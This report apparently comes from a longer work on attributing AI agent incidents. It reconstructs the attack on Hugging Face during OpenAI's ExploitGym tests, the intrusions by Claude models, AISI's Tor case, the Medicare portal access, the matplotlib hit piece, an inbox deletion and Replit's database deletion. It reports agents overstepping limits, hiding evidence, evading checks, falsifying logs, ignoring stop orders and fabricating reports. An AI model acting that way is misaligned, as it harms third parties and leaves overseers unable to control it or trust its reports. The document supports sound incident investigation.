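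The names also confused the human investigators. Wijk and colleagues first took "PHASEONE" to be a stage in one of the agents' projects, and learned only on their last visit to OpenAI that it was part of an agent's name. They were also unsure whether each name always referred to the same agent. Once they had nearly all of the transcripts, they could trace almost any message to the run that produced it, and concluded that a name usually referred to a single agent, with occasional mix-ups.

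### An outside team inside OpenAI

Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Ryan Greenblatt, of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, joined them on contract. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits between 29 July and 16 August, and spoke in some depth with nine of its researchers.

The arrangement gave the investigators far more access than outsiders normally get, but OpenAI controlled much of it. OpenAI set the period under review, 26 June to 13 July, and supplied all the data, because the investigators could not search its systems. OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the report, although the investigators write that it removed nothing important to their conclusions except in places they mark. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, which it valued at roughly $400,000. The investigators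 stand by their findings, but acknowledge that they made some judgement calls in the drafting partly to avoid discouraging other companies from inviting outsiders.

The team worked from two sets of records. The first was OpenAI's copy of the message board, made on 20 July. It contained about 1.2 million entries, mostly fragments of files, which the team reassembled into more than 70,000 messages and files. The second was about 1,300 agent transcripts, including the models' written reasoning. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens.

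OpenAI at first supplied a much smaller set of about 285 transcripts, which it had picked by searching for signs of steps in the intrusion that it already knew about. To see how much was missing, the investigators took 100 random messages from the board and looked for the agent that had written each one. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the team could find the author of only three of those. OpenAI later found six, and its own larger check suggested that the transcripts held about 30% of the relevant activity. If the investigation had ended after two visits, as it nearly did, its account of the attack would have rested on a minority of the agents' actions.

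For the third visit, OpenAI searched more broadly, collecting every ExploitGym transcript from the two models involved that mentioned the new board's location. The investigators then repeated their test with another 100 messages. They traced 93 to the exact tool calls that posted them, and six more to an agent but not to a specific call. The categories in their breakdown add up to 101, so one of the smaller counts must be slightly off. They conclude that the agents in the transcripts produced well over 95% of the activity on the board.

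Coverage of the actions themselves is lower, at a bit over 90%. Some transcripts end too early, and others are missing a stretch because the agent's container reset to an earlier state. Two of the 100 messages were written during one of these missing stretches. The agent that wrote them later mentions, in its reasoning, finding messages on the board that it had no memory of sending. An investigator with only that transcript would have found no record of the agent writing them.

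The copy of the board may also be incomplete. Agents had regained administrator access to Artifactory by 19 July, the day before OpenAI made the copy, and could have deleted or changed entries. The investigators had no transcripts from 19 July to check, but they think this is unlikely because the agents had little reason to do it and every observed attempt had failed. Agents also exchanged some messages elsewhere, including through Hugging Face's platform.

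### Putting times to the actions

The transcripts gave approximate start and end times for each run but none for the actions in between, and OpenAI said it could not reconstruct the missing timestamps within the available time and computing power. The investigators estimated them from the occasional command that returned the actual time, for instance when an agent asked the computer for the date. They used these times as fixed points and spaced the actions between them evenly.

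The investigators tested the method by hiding known times one at a time and estimating each from its neighbours. Across about 139,000 such tests, the median error was about 12 seconds, 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes, and the worst was about nine hours out. The investigators point out that these results overstate the method's accuracy, because known times tend to occur close together and the test therefore provides little evidence about long stretches without any. OpenAI also retrieved the exact times of 20 actions, which showed that ten fixed points were accurate to within seconds and ten estimates to within a few minutes.

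That is good enough to reconstruct a four-day incident, but less reliable for deciding which of two agents did something first, which can matter when assigning responsibility. One search of the transcripts placed an event before the message board was created, and the investigators suspect that the time, the order of the transcript or the classification was wrong.

### False entries in the transcripts

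About 7% of the transcripts contained some falsified tool-call records, though all of those that the investigators found were small in scale.

The investigators expect the true share to be somewhat higher, because their search missed at least one case they knew about. They looked for larger or subtler falsification and found none, but could not rule it out. According to their written reasoning, the agents were trying to hide cheating from an automated scorer, not from people. They wrote that the scorer would read the transcripts and fail any agent that had cheated, but OpenAI was not using such a scorer.

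OpenAI's own report says that none of the tampering the company observed affected the logs its graders or monitors see. This seems to conflict with the false entries that Wijk and colleagues found in the transcripts OpenAI gave them. Both accounts can be true only if the graders and monitors read a different record, which would then have been the better evidence.

Investigators can partly guard against false entries by comparing sources, because a false entry in one transcript does not change the message board or another agent's transcript. A search for agents that had manipulated their written reasoning found no evidence that any had. Hugging Face's log is a weaker check than it looks, because it probably came from the Modal customer's sandbox, which the agents fully controlled.

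### AI analysts and their mistakes

The three investigators could not have read 1,300 transcripts of this length in six days, so they gave most of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. The agents searched the transcripts, labelled behaviour and wrote summaries, often by directing other agents, and produced well over a thousand pages. The investigators checked what they could by hand, but both the transcripts and the analysis were hard to interpret without context. They ran twelve searches across the full set of transcripts, but did not have time to read much of the output from some of these searches.

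They found several errors, some only after a while. One analyst left a large amount of data out of a chart. Another described nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. An early search for deception missed all the falsified tool-call records. A later search for agents that had considered warning a human returned ten cases, of which between three and six were real.

The analysts also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reading about. In one case, an agent submitted a malicious code change to a private Hugging Face repository and described it as a harmless diagnostic. The analyst's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. A second analyst, asked to review the case, thought the first might have overstated how concerning the behaviour was, partly because the other agents on the board had approved the change. Such mistakes are particularly harmful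 in an investigation meant to establish who did what and why, and checking a summary's facts would not necessarily reveal them.

The investigators also worried that the analysts might deliberately mislead them. GPT-5.6 Sol had cooperated with other agents in the attack, and reading the transcripts might have prompted it to do so again. The investigators noticed no lies but are not confident that they would have noticed any. They believe that a competent human with enough time would have avoided most of the errors, but that the investigation would have been completely infeasible without AI in the time they had.

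The mistakes do not affect every finding equally. An AI analyst also traced the 100 sampled messages, but each answer there is a specific tool call containing the message, which anyone with the transcript can confirm. The figure of about 700 agents that joined the attack comes from a search in which the model judged whether each agent's behaviour counted as joining. Findings about motive depend even more on the analysts' interpretation.

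### Which links the evidence established

The evidence links the attack to OpenAI beyond reasonable doubt. Hugging Face and OpenAI found matching evidence in separate investigations, OpenAI's transcripts record its agents carrying out the attack, and OpenAI admitted responsibility against its own interest. This evidence would probably still fall short of the standard for naming a responsible party under the strict tiers that Sardianos and colleagues propose, because OpenAI's own systems produced most of the records and nobody had sealed them beforehand. Few people would doubt the conclusion for that reason.

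The identity of the models is nearly as certain. Wijk and colleagues attribute about 95% of the agents in the attack to an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent, and about 5% to GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also attributes particular acts to each model. It says that one GPT-5.6 agent used a credential from the message board to read ten protected rows of a dataset, and that the research model was responsible for the main chain of compromises. The outside team cannot exclude a small contribution from another model. OpenAI's search covered only these two models, so messages from a third would have had no identified author, and only one message in the sample of 100 lacked one.

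Investigators can also identify many individual agents, and for some steps the records show how one agent's work led to another's. At around 08:00 UTC on 9 July, the agent that had founded the board came across a restricted dataset on Hugging Face and asked whether anyone had credentials. An agent called 38148c found some on the morning of 10 July. Early the next day the same agent found a way to read files on a Hugging Face server, and that afternoon another, JAN183411, became the first to run its own commands there. The investigators think another agent, MARB051, gave 38148c its assignment, because 38148c's reasoning mentions reporting back to that name. They could not check this inference because they added it after leaving OpenAI's offices.

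Knowing which agent acted first only partly settles which agents were responsible for the harm. Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90% joined in. Once a method was on the board, hundreds of agents could use it, and some repeated the same steps on other servers. For most of the later damage, removing any one agent would probably have changed little, so almost none of them would count as a cause under the but-for test. PHASEONE[big], the most prominent organiser on the board, is not an obvious culprit either. Nine out of 30 randomly chosen agents had at some point received work that originated with it, but it played only a secondary role in the attack on Hugging Face.

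The accounts disagree about motive. Hugging Face inferred that the agents wanted to steal the solutions to their test, and OpenAI also describes them as looking for answers. Wijk and colleagues think most of the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked. They base this on 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour. An AI analyst found that 97 of them were interested in the scorer and 89 in solutions or other agents' transcripts. When it had to pick one main motive for each agent, it chose the scorer for about 60% and solutions or transcripts for about 30%. Wijk and colleagues did not check these labels closely and say the two motives were often hard to tell apart, so the disagreement remains open.

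The evidence about the conditions that led to the attack is good but falls short of proof. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and that these made up 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the board. Agents that were allowed more reasoning were also more likely to take part. This suggests that impossible tasks and persistence drove agents to the board. A direct test would rerun the incident with solvable tasks or without the board, but OpenAI has deactivated and encrypted the research model, and the outside team could not query it. In a related experiment after the incident, OpenAI found that models attacked infrastructure during ExploitGym over 100 times less often when they ran with ChatGPT's software and standing instructions. This result points to the test setup as a major factor but does not show which part of it mattered in July.

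Nobody has explained why the attack subsided when it did. At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped simultaneously, including all eleven that the analysts had identified as the leading coordinators. The investigators suspect that some outside process ended the runs but do not know which. Hugging Face did not shut out the remaining agents until the following day, so its defences may have done less to end the attack than its timeline alone would suggest.

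The records don't settle most questions about human responsibility. The agents had instructions to use only one specified flaw in the target software, so no person had ordered the attack. But on 27 June on-call staff advised against stopping an evaluation that they knew was misusing Artifactory, and people at OpenAI approved the restart of the evaluations on 7 July. OpenAI concedes in its report that some early signals could have triggered a faster response. Its agreement with the outside team excluded the quality of OpenAI's safeguards and investigation, and OpenAI is still reviewing how it handles such incidents. The agents' transcripts can't show what the on-call staff knew on 27 June or why they thought it safe to let the run continue.

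## Incidents traced through developers' own session logs

After OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face attack on 21 July, Anthropic checked whether its own models had done anything similar during cybersecurity tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026), published on 30 July, reports that Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organisations. In each test, the model had to retrieve hidden information by attacking a fictional target. The model was told it had no internet access, but it did, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside company whose test environment the models used.

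### Six runs out of 141,006

Starting on 23 July, Anthropic reviewed all 141,006 evaluation runs in which a model could have reached the internet. It stopped its cyber evaluations that day after finding suspicious transcripts, and by the next day it had used the transcripts to trace all three incidents to six runs. Anthropic does not explain how it searched the transcripts or estimate how many incidents it could have missed.

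The earliest incident dated from April, so the evidence had been available for about three months. Anthropic concedes that it and Irregular could have reviewed transcripts or network logs more thoroughly. Nobody outside had raised an alarm either, and the two organisations that Anthropic had managed to reach by 30 July had not noticed anything.

In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company because its web domain had the same name as the test's fictional target. The model took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of production data. The company's server logs might have shown a break-in, but only someone with the test instructions could have discovered why it happened.

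In another incident, an outside party did detect part of the activity. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. PyPI's security systems automatically removed it after about an hour, but by then 15 real systems had downloaded and run it. One was a security company's malware scanner, and the model used credentials from it to get further into that company's systems. PyPI had the package and the account that uploaded it, which the model had registered with a free email address, but no one traced either to Anthropic. Anthropic contacted PyPI with technical details after its own search.

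The remaining incident involved an unreleased research model that scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application.

The transcripts also contain evidence about whether the models knew their targets were real, although a model's written reasoning is an imperfect guide to why it acted. The research model noticed that the machine it had entered belonged to a cloud account unrelated to the exercise, concluded that the target was real and stopped. Mythos 5 wrote that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay", but then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation, partly because the systems' clocks showed the year 2026. In all four runs, Opus 4.7 recognised that it had reached a real system and carried on.

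Anthropic's explanation of the four Opus runs is not quite consistent. In describing the incident, it says that the model decided in two of the runs that the real company must be part of the exercise. In its later analysis, it applies that explanation to every run in which a model recognised a real target and continued. The difference matters because an agent that misunderstands the limits of a test needs a different remedy from one that knowingly exceeds them. Readers could not check the other two runs because Anthropic withheld the transcripts to protect the victims. It promised to publish a lightly redacted transcript of the PyPI incident within a week and to make others available when it could.

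The search probably uncovered an OpenAI incident as well. Anthropic notified Irregular on 27 July, and two days later OpenAI learned from Irregular, its testing partner, that its models had also reached the internet from Irregular's test environment. *Third-party cyber evaluations involving OpenAI models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a model that broke into a real website whose domain matched the name of a fictional target, then found and used credentials to operate the site.

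Anthropic and OpenAI may be describing the same website. Both incidents took place in Irregular's environment and involved the same kind of coincidence, but neither company says the site was the same. If it was, its owner would have records of several break-ins by models from two companies and might struggle to tell which model caused which damage. Irregular would be better placed to find out because it worked with both companies.

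### An agent that edited its public traces

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, discovered its incident through a network alert. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), on the morning of 28 July its security monitoring detected data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. Within minutes, the staff running the evaluation began reviewing the agent's activity. They found that it had proposed a malicious code change to a real open-source project on GitHub, and stopped every run within an hour of the alert.

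AISI then reviewed all 122 runs of the evaluation, using automated transcript scans and manual analysis by experts. In ten runs it found 19 actions outside the limits of the test. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two, both in a single run. Most of the actions belonged to one sustained effort by one agent, so they don't amount to 19 separate incidents. The count of runs is therefore easier to interpret than the count of actions, which depends on where an investigator decides one action ends and another begins.

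AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access to download tools, so outgoing traffic was not suspicious in itself. The unsanctioned activity began on 25 July. AISI noticed it three days later, when general security monitoring detected one agent using Tor to get round restrictions on GitHub. AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the evaluation while it ran, so an agent using an ordinary connection might have continued for longer.

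Outsiders saw more of this activity than of the Claude incidents. A human maintainer refused the malicious change, and a member of the public who distrusted the code opened it in an isolated environment. But the accounts they dealt with used false identities that the agent had created to pressure the maintainer. When someone publicly challenged the change, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless and considered switching to a new identity.

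The law firm Lowenstein Sandler points out that the agent under investigation was also creating and changing the evidence. A transcript written by separate software is useful in such a case because it can preserve the edits, while the public page might show only the cleaned-up version.

The agents also used one another's accounts. One left public messages on GitHub that offered to collaborate and explained how to reuse accounts and files it had left behind. Later agents found and used them. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol used a GitHub token (a credential that can replace a password) that another company's agent had left exposed. An investigator who relied on the account name in GitHub's records could therefore have attributed the actions of two models, from two companies, to one user. AISI could tell them apart because it had run both agents and had both transcripts. OpenAI learned of its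 model's involvement only when AISI told it on 3 August.

AISI could not establish when the agent understood it was acting in the real world, or how far it believed it was in a fictional scenario, and describes the evidence so far as mixed. The cause of the agent's behaviour is also uncertain. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe it could not solve the task within the rules, which might explain why it broke them. In other runs, an agent did so even when it had the instructions it needed.

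Before publishing, AISI worked with GitHub to remove the traces the agents had left behind. The removal was reasonable for the people affected, but outsiders may no longer be able to check AISI's account against the traces.

### The Medicare portal

Another retrospective search revealed the access to an Australian government portal in June. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives a timeline based on emails and text messages that a minister released to parliament. On 18 June (early on 19 June in Australia), an internal OpenAI agent was researching medical spending. It tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, then turned to a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme.

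OpenAI's security team had documented the access by 12 August, Australian time, after a review of what the company called "billions" of evaluation and training runs. OpenAI began this review after the Hugging Face attack, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. After documenting the access, OpenAI took almost another month to email Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, on 10 September. It explained this second delay by saying it had been "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*.

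OpenAI's email went to an inbox for security tips from the public, and nobody at the agency noticed it for almost 36 hours. OpenAI wrote that the model had read parts of the server's program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created and read back a small test file. The company had found no evidence that the model had reached patient records or personal information, and it offered to provide supporting evidence.

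Services Australia began checking the report on Monday 14 September. The next day, with help from staff who test systems by attacking them, it confirmed that the portal had a vulnerability. This made OpenAI's account plausible but did not prove that a particular agent had exploited the vulnerability in June. To confirm that independently, the agency would need the portal's logs from June or some remaining trace of the test file.

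The agency had not itself detected the intrusion. According to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026), Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the government's investigation would examine why. OpenAI's finding about patient records has some independent support, since the portal held only aggregated statistics and no individual medical or financial records. Albanese also said three other websites might have had contact with the agent, but Information Age reports that his deputy, Richard Marles, later said those interactions appeared to be normal and limited to public information.

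It is less clear what the agent understood. Albanese said that the portal had repeatedly blocked the agent and that the agent "didn't accept ‘no’ for an answer". It might have recognised these refusals as a prohibition or treated them as technical faults to work around. A server log can show that the agent kept trying after a refusal, but its transcript, which OpenAI holds, would be better evidence of how it interpreted that refusal.

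### A provider looking for a customer's agents

In the incidents above, the organisation that searched the transcripts had run the agents itself or worked with the tester that ran them. When a customer misuses a model, the provider may know little about the person behind the account.

In September 2025, Anthropic detected suspicious use of Claude Code. Over the next ten days, it traced the activity across accounts, banned the accounts as it identified them, and notified affected organisations. In a report that November, it described an espionage campaign against about 30 targets, with a small number of successful intrusions. Anthropic named the group GTG-1002 and attributed it with high confidence to the Chinese state.

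Anthropic could use the account records to link the model's actions to one another and to particular customers. It had to infer separately that those customers were connected to a government, and it published little of the evidence for this. Claude sometimes overstated what it had found or claimed to have obtained credentials that did not work, so Anthropic would have needed evidence from the target to prove that an intrusion reported in a transcript had taken place.

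### What starts a search

Anthropic detected GTG-1002 through its own monitoring, and OpenAI's monitoring also caught a more recent incident. On 20 September, an OpenAI agent in training got round its network restrictions and reached a public chatbot while trying to identify the author of a blog post. Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI* reports that OpenAI's monitoring detected this about 15 minutes later and that a human reviewer started work three minutes after that.

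| Incident | What started the search | Time from first access or unsanctioned act to discovery |
|---|---|---|
| Claude models in three organisations' systems | OpenAI's disclosure about its own agents | About three months for the earliest case |
| Agents in AISI's evaluation | A network alert about Tor traffic | About three days |
| OpenAI agent on the Medicare portal | A review following the Hugging Face attack | Just under eight weeks |
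| OpenAI agent reaching a chatbot | Monitoring of the training run | About 15 minutes |

In the first three cases, session logs identified the agent but did not prompt anyone to look for it, because the organisations either were not reviewing their logs closely enough or were not checking them for this behaviour.

The pattern in the table is probably less general than it looks. Retrospective reviews find incidents that earlier monitoring missed, while an organisation that stops an agent at once may have nothing to report publicly. Published incidents therefore tend to overrepresent those that were discovered late. They show that organisations can overlook adequate records for months, but not how often this happens.

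Detection was again prompt on 20 September, but OpenAI stopped the run only after about two and a half hours. It also found earlier cases in which agents had reached outside services by a similar route, and the monitoring had underrated the seriousness of some of them. When an agent did not get the information it was looking for, reviewers sometimes assumed that its attempt to reach the internet had failed, although the requests had gone out. A reviewer who judges an alert by whether the agent found what it was looking for can miss an intrusion that the log correctly records.

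What an organisation finds also depends on what it looks for. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* explains that the company first treated the attack mainly as a security problem, and later concluded that the models had resorted to unacceptable strategies to solve hard tasks. The company widened its review, and MeriTalk's *OpenAI Notifies Dozens of Third Parties About ‘Misaligned’ AI Model Activity* reports that its categories now include "agent spam", in which agents post material on other people's websites. A search limited to break-ins could easily have missed such posts.

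By 25 September OpenAI had notified dozens of outside organisations. Mint's *OpenAI Warns of Rogue AI Agents Targeting Over 100 Organisations* later reported that the number was above a hundred and that around 50 petabytes of data were under review. The company expects the work to take months. Even if every transcript is kept, an investigator may not be able to find the relevant one quickly among that much data, particularly if the victim has not reported an address or a date to search for.

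### Investigations that companies run on themselves

Most of these accounts come from the company whose agent did the harm or from the organisation that was testing it. Their admissions about whose agent it was are credible. Anthropic, for example, had little to gain from inventing three intrusions that at least two of the victims had not noticed. Anthropic's judgements about extent and motive deserve more caution. It concluded that its incidents were closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. The misconfigured environment supports that view, but the strongest evidence against it is the Opus runs that continued against a real company, and outsiders could not read the logs of those runs.

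A company also decides when the public hears about an incident. Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception* describes six cases of unexpected model behaviour that OpenAI published in September, along with a new framework for disclosing such cases sooner. OpenAI had discovered at least three of them on 25 May. In one, a model looking up earnings in a Californian county used an exposed key without authorisation. When it failed to find the figures, it made some up and presented them as data from the requested source.

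In another case, discovered on 9 July, several instances of a model in training had inserted instructions into their own summaries to hide mistakes or misconduct from the user. An investigator who read only those summaries to save time could have missed what the full transcripts contained.

Outsiders uncovered one incident without a company's transcripts. Researchers led by the Nightingale Collective found roughly 17,000 posts by AI agents on DSEwiki, a German software developers' wiki that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. The wiki's software kept old versions of its pages after moderators removed the posts. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that the researchers used this edit history to rebuild deleted pages.

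The public record was enough to expose the activity, but the researchers had weaker evidence about who ran the agents. According to Fortune (2026), the posting stopped abruptly after visitors connected with known OpenAI web addresses came to the site. The researchers inferred that OpenAI staff had discovered the activity and shut the agents down. The timing makes that a sensible inference, though someone else investigating the posts from inside OpenAI would have left similar traces. The link to OpenAI became firm only when the company acknowledged the incident, the day after the researchers published their report. Citizen Digital's *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency* notes that the company had not discussed the matter publicly until Reuters ran a story.

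Affected organisations could provide another check, but outsiders often do not know who they are. MeriTalk reports that OpenAI generally withholds their names when it needs to protect them, but leaves them free to identify themselves. Withholding names protects victims whose systems may still be vulnerable, but it also makes it harder for independent investigators to compare victims' logs with OpenAI's account.

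Independent reviewers with access to the transcripts could test more of these claims. Anthropic was discussing a review with METR, which helped investigate the Hugging Face attack. Under the proposal, METR would have access to all transcripts and could sample outputs from the relevant models. Sampling would let METR repeat parts of a run, which Wijk and colleagues could not do with OpenAI's research model. AISI also plans a review by METR, but the two were still discussing its scope when AISI published its report.

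The terms of such reviews can limit their value. Fortune points out that the terms of the Hugging Face review did not cover a separate compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure. On 9 September, US Senator Blumenthal (2026) wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that he was troubled by reports that the company had restricted independent auditing.

In the Medicare case, the Australian government is conducting its own forensic investigation with help from the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cyber intelligence agency. OpenAI does not set the terms of that investigation. Investigators can compare the supporting evidence OpenAI offered with the portal's records if Services Australia still has the logs from June.

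## Incidents where human and agent actions could not be separated

Anthropic, OpenAI and AISI could trace their agents because separate software had written a transcript of each run. Outside a test environment, people often let an agent use their own login, or approve work they have not read, and the records do not separate the person's actions from the agent's. The public evidence for four incidents between July 2025 and February 2026 consists mostly of screenshots, blog posts and company statements.

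### How a history becomes mixed

The simplest way for human and agent actions to become indistinguishable in a log is for the agent to use its user's credentials. If Carla connects an agent to her mailbox, the mail server receives a valid request from her account whether she or the agent deletes a message. The server may also record which application sent the request, but this identifies the agent only if Carla never uses that application herself.

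The same difficulty arises when several agents share one account, as happened on OpenAI's package server and with the GitHub token that models from two companies used. An operator can also run one agent on models from several providers, and each provider then has a record of only some of the calls that led to an action.

When a person edits an agent's draft and saves it, nothing shows who wrote which sentence unless the software kept the earlier version. The same problem arises with individual lines in code repositories. Approval is even harder to interpret, as with Bram and the faulty script. Users can often turn off approval requests, and then no approval is recorded for the particular action.

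An operator can stay anonymous and keep the agent's instructions private. When the account does something, outsiders then cannot tell whether the agent chose the action or was ordered to take it. Some agents can rewrite their own standing instructions, so even the operator may not know whether a person or the agent wrote the instruction that led to the action.

Shared credentials obscure who acted. Approvals and private instructions obscure who decided, even when nobody doubts that an agent acted.

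### The attack on a matplotlib maintainer

In February 2026 a GitHub account called crabby-rathbun proposed a small performance improvement to matplotlib, a widely used Python library for drawing charts. Willison noticed that the account's profile had crustacean emoji of the kind associated with OpenClaw, a program for running a personal AI agent. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, closed the proposal because the project required a human in the loop for new code and he had set the task aside for beginners. The account, which also used the name MJ Rathbun, replied with a link to an 1,100-word blog post that attacked him by name.

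There is good evidence that software wrote and published this post. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh collected the account's GitHub activity and found that it ran at regular intervals, day and night, from Tuesday evening to Friday morning. The post appeared eight hours into this 59-hour stretch. The account published long posts back to back, faster than a person could have written them by hand. They contained research on Shambaugh and obvious factual errors, and the prose had many features typical of AI-generated text.

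None of this rules out a human instruction. A person could hardly have kept up that activity alone for 59 hours, but the operator could have sent a single message at any time during the run telling the agent to attack somebody, and GitHub would have no record of it.

Six days after the post, someone claiming to be the operator published a statement on the agent's blog. Access to the blog did not identify the writer, because the agent had it too, so Shambaugh looked for clues in the spelling and punctuation. The statement had spelling errors, wandered more than the agent's posts, and used curly apostrophes, as word processors do, where the agent's posts used straight ones. These differences are reasonable evidence that a person wrote the statement, though anyone could have faked them.

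The operator described the project as a "social experiment" to see whether an agent could contribute to scientific software, and had told the agent to find bugs, submit fixes, manage its own schedule and blog about its work. Most of the operator's messages were short. When the agent reported a comment on its code, the operator usually replied, "you respond, dont ask me". The operator denied ordering the attack or reviewing the post before publication, and claimed to have told the agent afterwards only to act more professionally.

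One clause of this denial reads "I did tell it what to say or how to respond". The word "not" is presumably missing, since the clauses on either side are both denials. But read literally, the clause is an admission, and the statement is the only direct evidence of what the operator told the agent.

The agent's comments partly support the statement. In one, it wrote that guidance to stop arguing with maintainers had come only after the incident. In the same comment, it named itself as the person who had deployed it, and Shambaugh thought the comment was too confused to be strong evidence.

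The operator also published the agent's SOUL.md, a file of plain-language instructions that sets an OpenClaw agent's personality. The file described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and included instructions not to stand down if it was right, to champion free speech, and not to be an asshole. A follow-up post by the agent contained the same text apart from the last few lines. The operator controlled the machine and could have supplied both copies, which weakens the match as corroboration.

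By default, OpenClaw invites the agent to edit this file. Some lines contain mistakes that look human, while others read like a model wrote them. In a passage of the statement quoted on Hacker News, the operator could not say which model had introduced or changed the lines about standing down and free speech. The operator might have written the combative lines, or the agent might have gradually added them while reading Moltbook, a social network for AI agents to which the operator had connected it.

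Shambaugh put the odds at 75% that the agent wrote the attack without direction, 20% that the operator ordered or approved it, and 5% that a human was posing as an agent. He gave operator direction a substantial chance mainly because the operator was anonymous, could not be verified, and waited six days to speak. One commenter on his post found the attack too different in tone from the agent's other writing and suspected a person was directing it as a kind of role play. It is also plausible that a human was posing as an agent. Shambaugh cites an early Tsinghua University study that attributed an estimated 54% of Moltbook activity to humans masquerading as bots, and 404 Media wrote of an "alleged" AI agent.

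The possibility that a human directed the agent was therefore never ruled out. The operator's admission also established less than Yao's discussion of the case might suggest, because it linked the agent to a person without naming that person. AI Investigations, a collection of incident case files whose maintainer signs only as ESI, still listed the attribution as blocked in June 2026.

The most useful missing evidence would be the session log from the operator's virtual machine, including every message to the agent, and dated versions of SOUL.md. The model providers could have checked parts of such a log, but the operator had switched between several of them so that no one company had a complete record. If the providers kept data for 30 days, as is common in the industry, they had deleted most of their entries by mid-March.

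Shambaugh thinks the agent's exact degree of autonomy matters little to everyone else. If someone ordered the attack, agents have made targeted harassment easy to carry out and hard to trace. If nobody did, a fairly tame configuration was enough to produce it. He is right about the danger to future victims, but ordering a personal attack is very different from failing to supervise an agent that wrote one, and that difference matters when judging the operator.

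### The inbox that an agent began to empty

Later the same month, Summer Yue, who leads alignment work at Meta, described an OpenClaw agent deleting her email against her instructions. Everyone accepts that the agent did this, but it is unclear why.

Willison (2026) reproduces Yue's words and describes her screenshots. Yue had told the agent to suggest what to archive or delete and to do nothing until she said so. The screenshots show it running commands on her mail account, including one annotated as a "nuclear option" to trash everything older than 15 February that was not on a list of messages to keep. At 6:00 PM Yue asked what was happening. Over the next three minutes she sent three messages telling it to stop, but the commands continued. She wrote that she had to run to the Mac mini hosting the agent to stop it.

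Yue blamed compaction, which replaces older turns with a summary. She said her instruction had worked on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, and the summary left the instruction out. Her account is plausible because she knows the subject and it fits Shah and Kathrotia's description of how poorly user constraints survive compaction, but it is still her own reconstruction. CoClaw's *Summer Yue and the Inbox Deletion That Made Approval Feel Fragile* notes that no session log, full prompt or vendor's analysis is public, and that another instruction might have overridden the one to wait. According to CoClaw's summary of press reports, she had also encouraged the agent to be proactive.

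Compaction could explain why the agent started deleting without permission, but not why it kept deleting after Yue ordered it to stop. Her messages may have waited in a queue until the current run finished, which would be a fault in the software around the model, or they may have reached the model without changing its behaviour, which would be a failure of the model itself. A screenshot of the chat would look the same in both cases, but the log of model calls would show whether her messages had reached the model before the next command.

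Accounts differ on basic facts. CoClaw dates Yue's post to 20 February and AI Investigations dates the incident to 22 February, while Willison's entry is from 23 February. The title of the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) describes only an attempt to delete her emails, and the screenshots alone don't show how many the agent removed. Her mail provider could presumably count the deletions, but its log would probably list them under Yue's own account, so anyone relying on that log alone would conclude that she had deleted the emails herself.

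### False statements about a deleted database

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who founded SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, was building an app with Replit's coding agent. The agent deleted the app's live database, which held 1,206 records of executives and more than 1,196 company profiles, although Lemkin had told it to make no changes without permission.

The user did not see the agent delete his production database. According to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database, faked data, told fibs* (2025), he wondered in his first post whether Replit had deleted it since his last session. He asked the agent for an explanation, and it replied that it had run commands without authorisation, panicked when database queries came back empty, and ignored an instruction to wait for human approval. Fortune (2025) quotes the agent calling the deletion "a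 catastrophic failure on my part".

The agent then told Lemkin that it had destroyed every version of the database, so a rollback, which returns an app to an earlier saved state, could not restore it. Lemkin tried the rollback anyway, and it worked. A user who believed the agent might have given up on recovering the data, so the false statement could have done more lasting damage than the deletion.

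Lemkin called the agent's claim about rollback a lie, but the evidence for deception is mixed. SaaStr, in its own account, accuses the agent of trying to conceal the deletion, but also notes that the agent had no access to Replit's internal documentation on backups, so the claim could have been a confident guess. The agent's other conduct looks worse, because Lemkin complained that it had covered up bugs with fake data and fake reports, and in one case it filled a database with 4,000 fictional people. An investigator would therefore have to consider that the app's contents, as well as the agent's explanations, might be false. AI Investigations calls an agent's statements about itself "artifacts, not testimony", and the confession deserves the same caution as the claim about rollback. The word "panicked" is poor evidence of what led the model to issue the command, since it is a conventional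 word for a person in that position.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, gave better evidence of the deletion when he publicly confirmed that the agent had deleted data from the production database. He had access to the company's systems and nothing to gain from a false admission, but Replit did not publish the records he relied on. Lemkin later told Fortune that he should have challenged the agent when it said it had deleted the database, because he would have found out it was wrong. He more likely meant that the data was recoverable, although his words taken literally would mean that no deletion took place.

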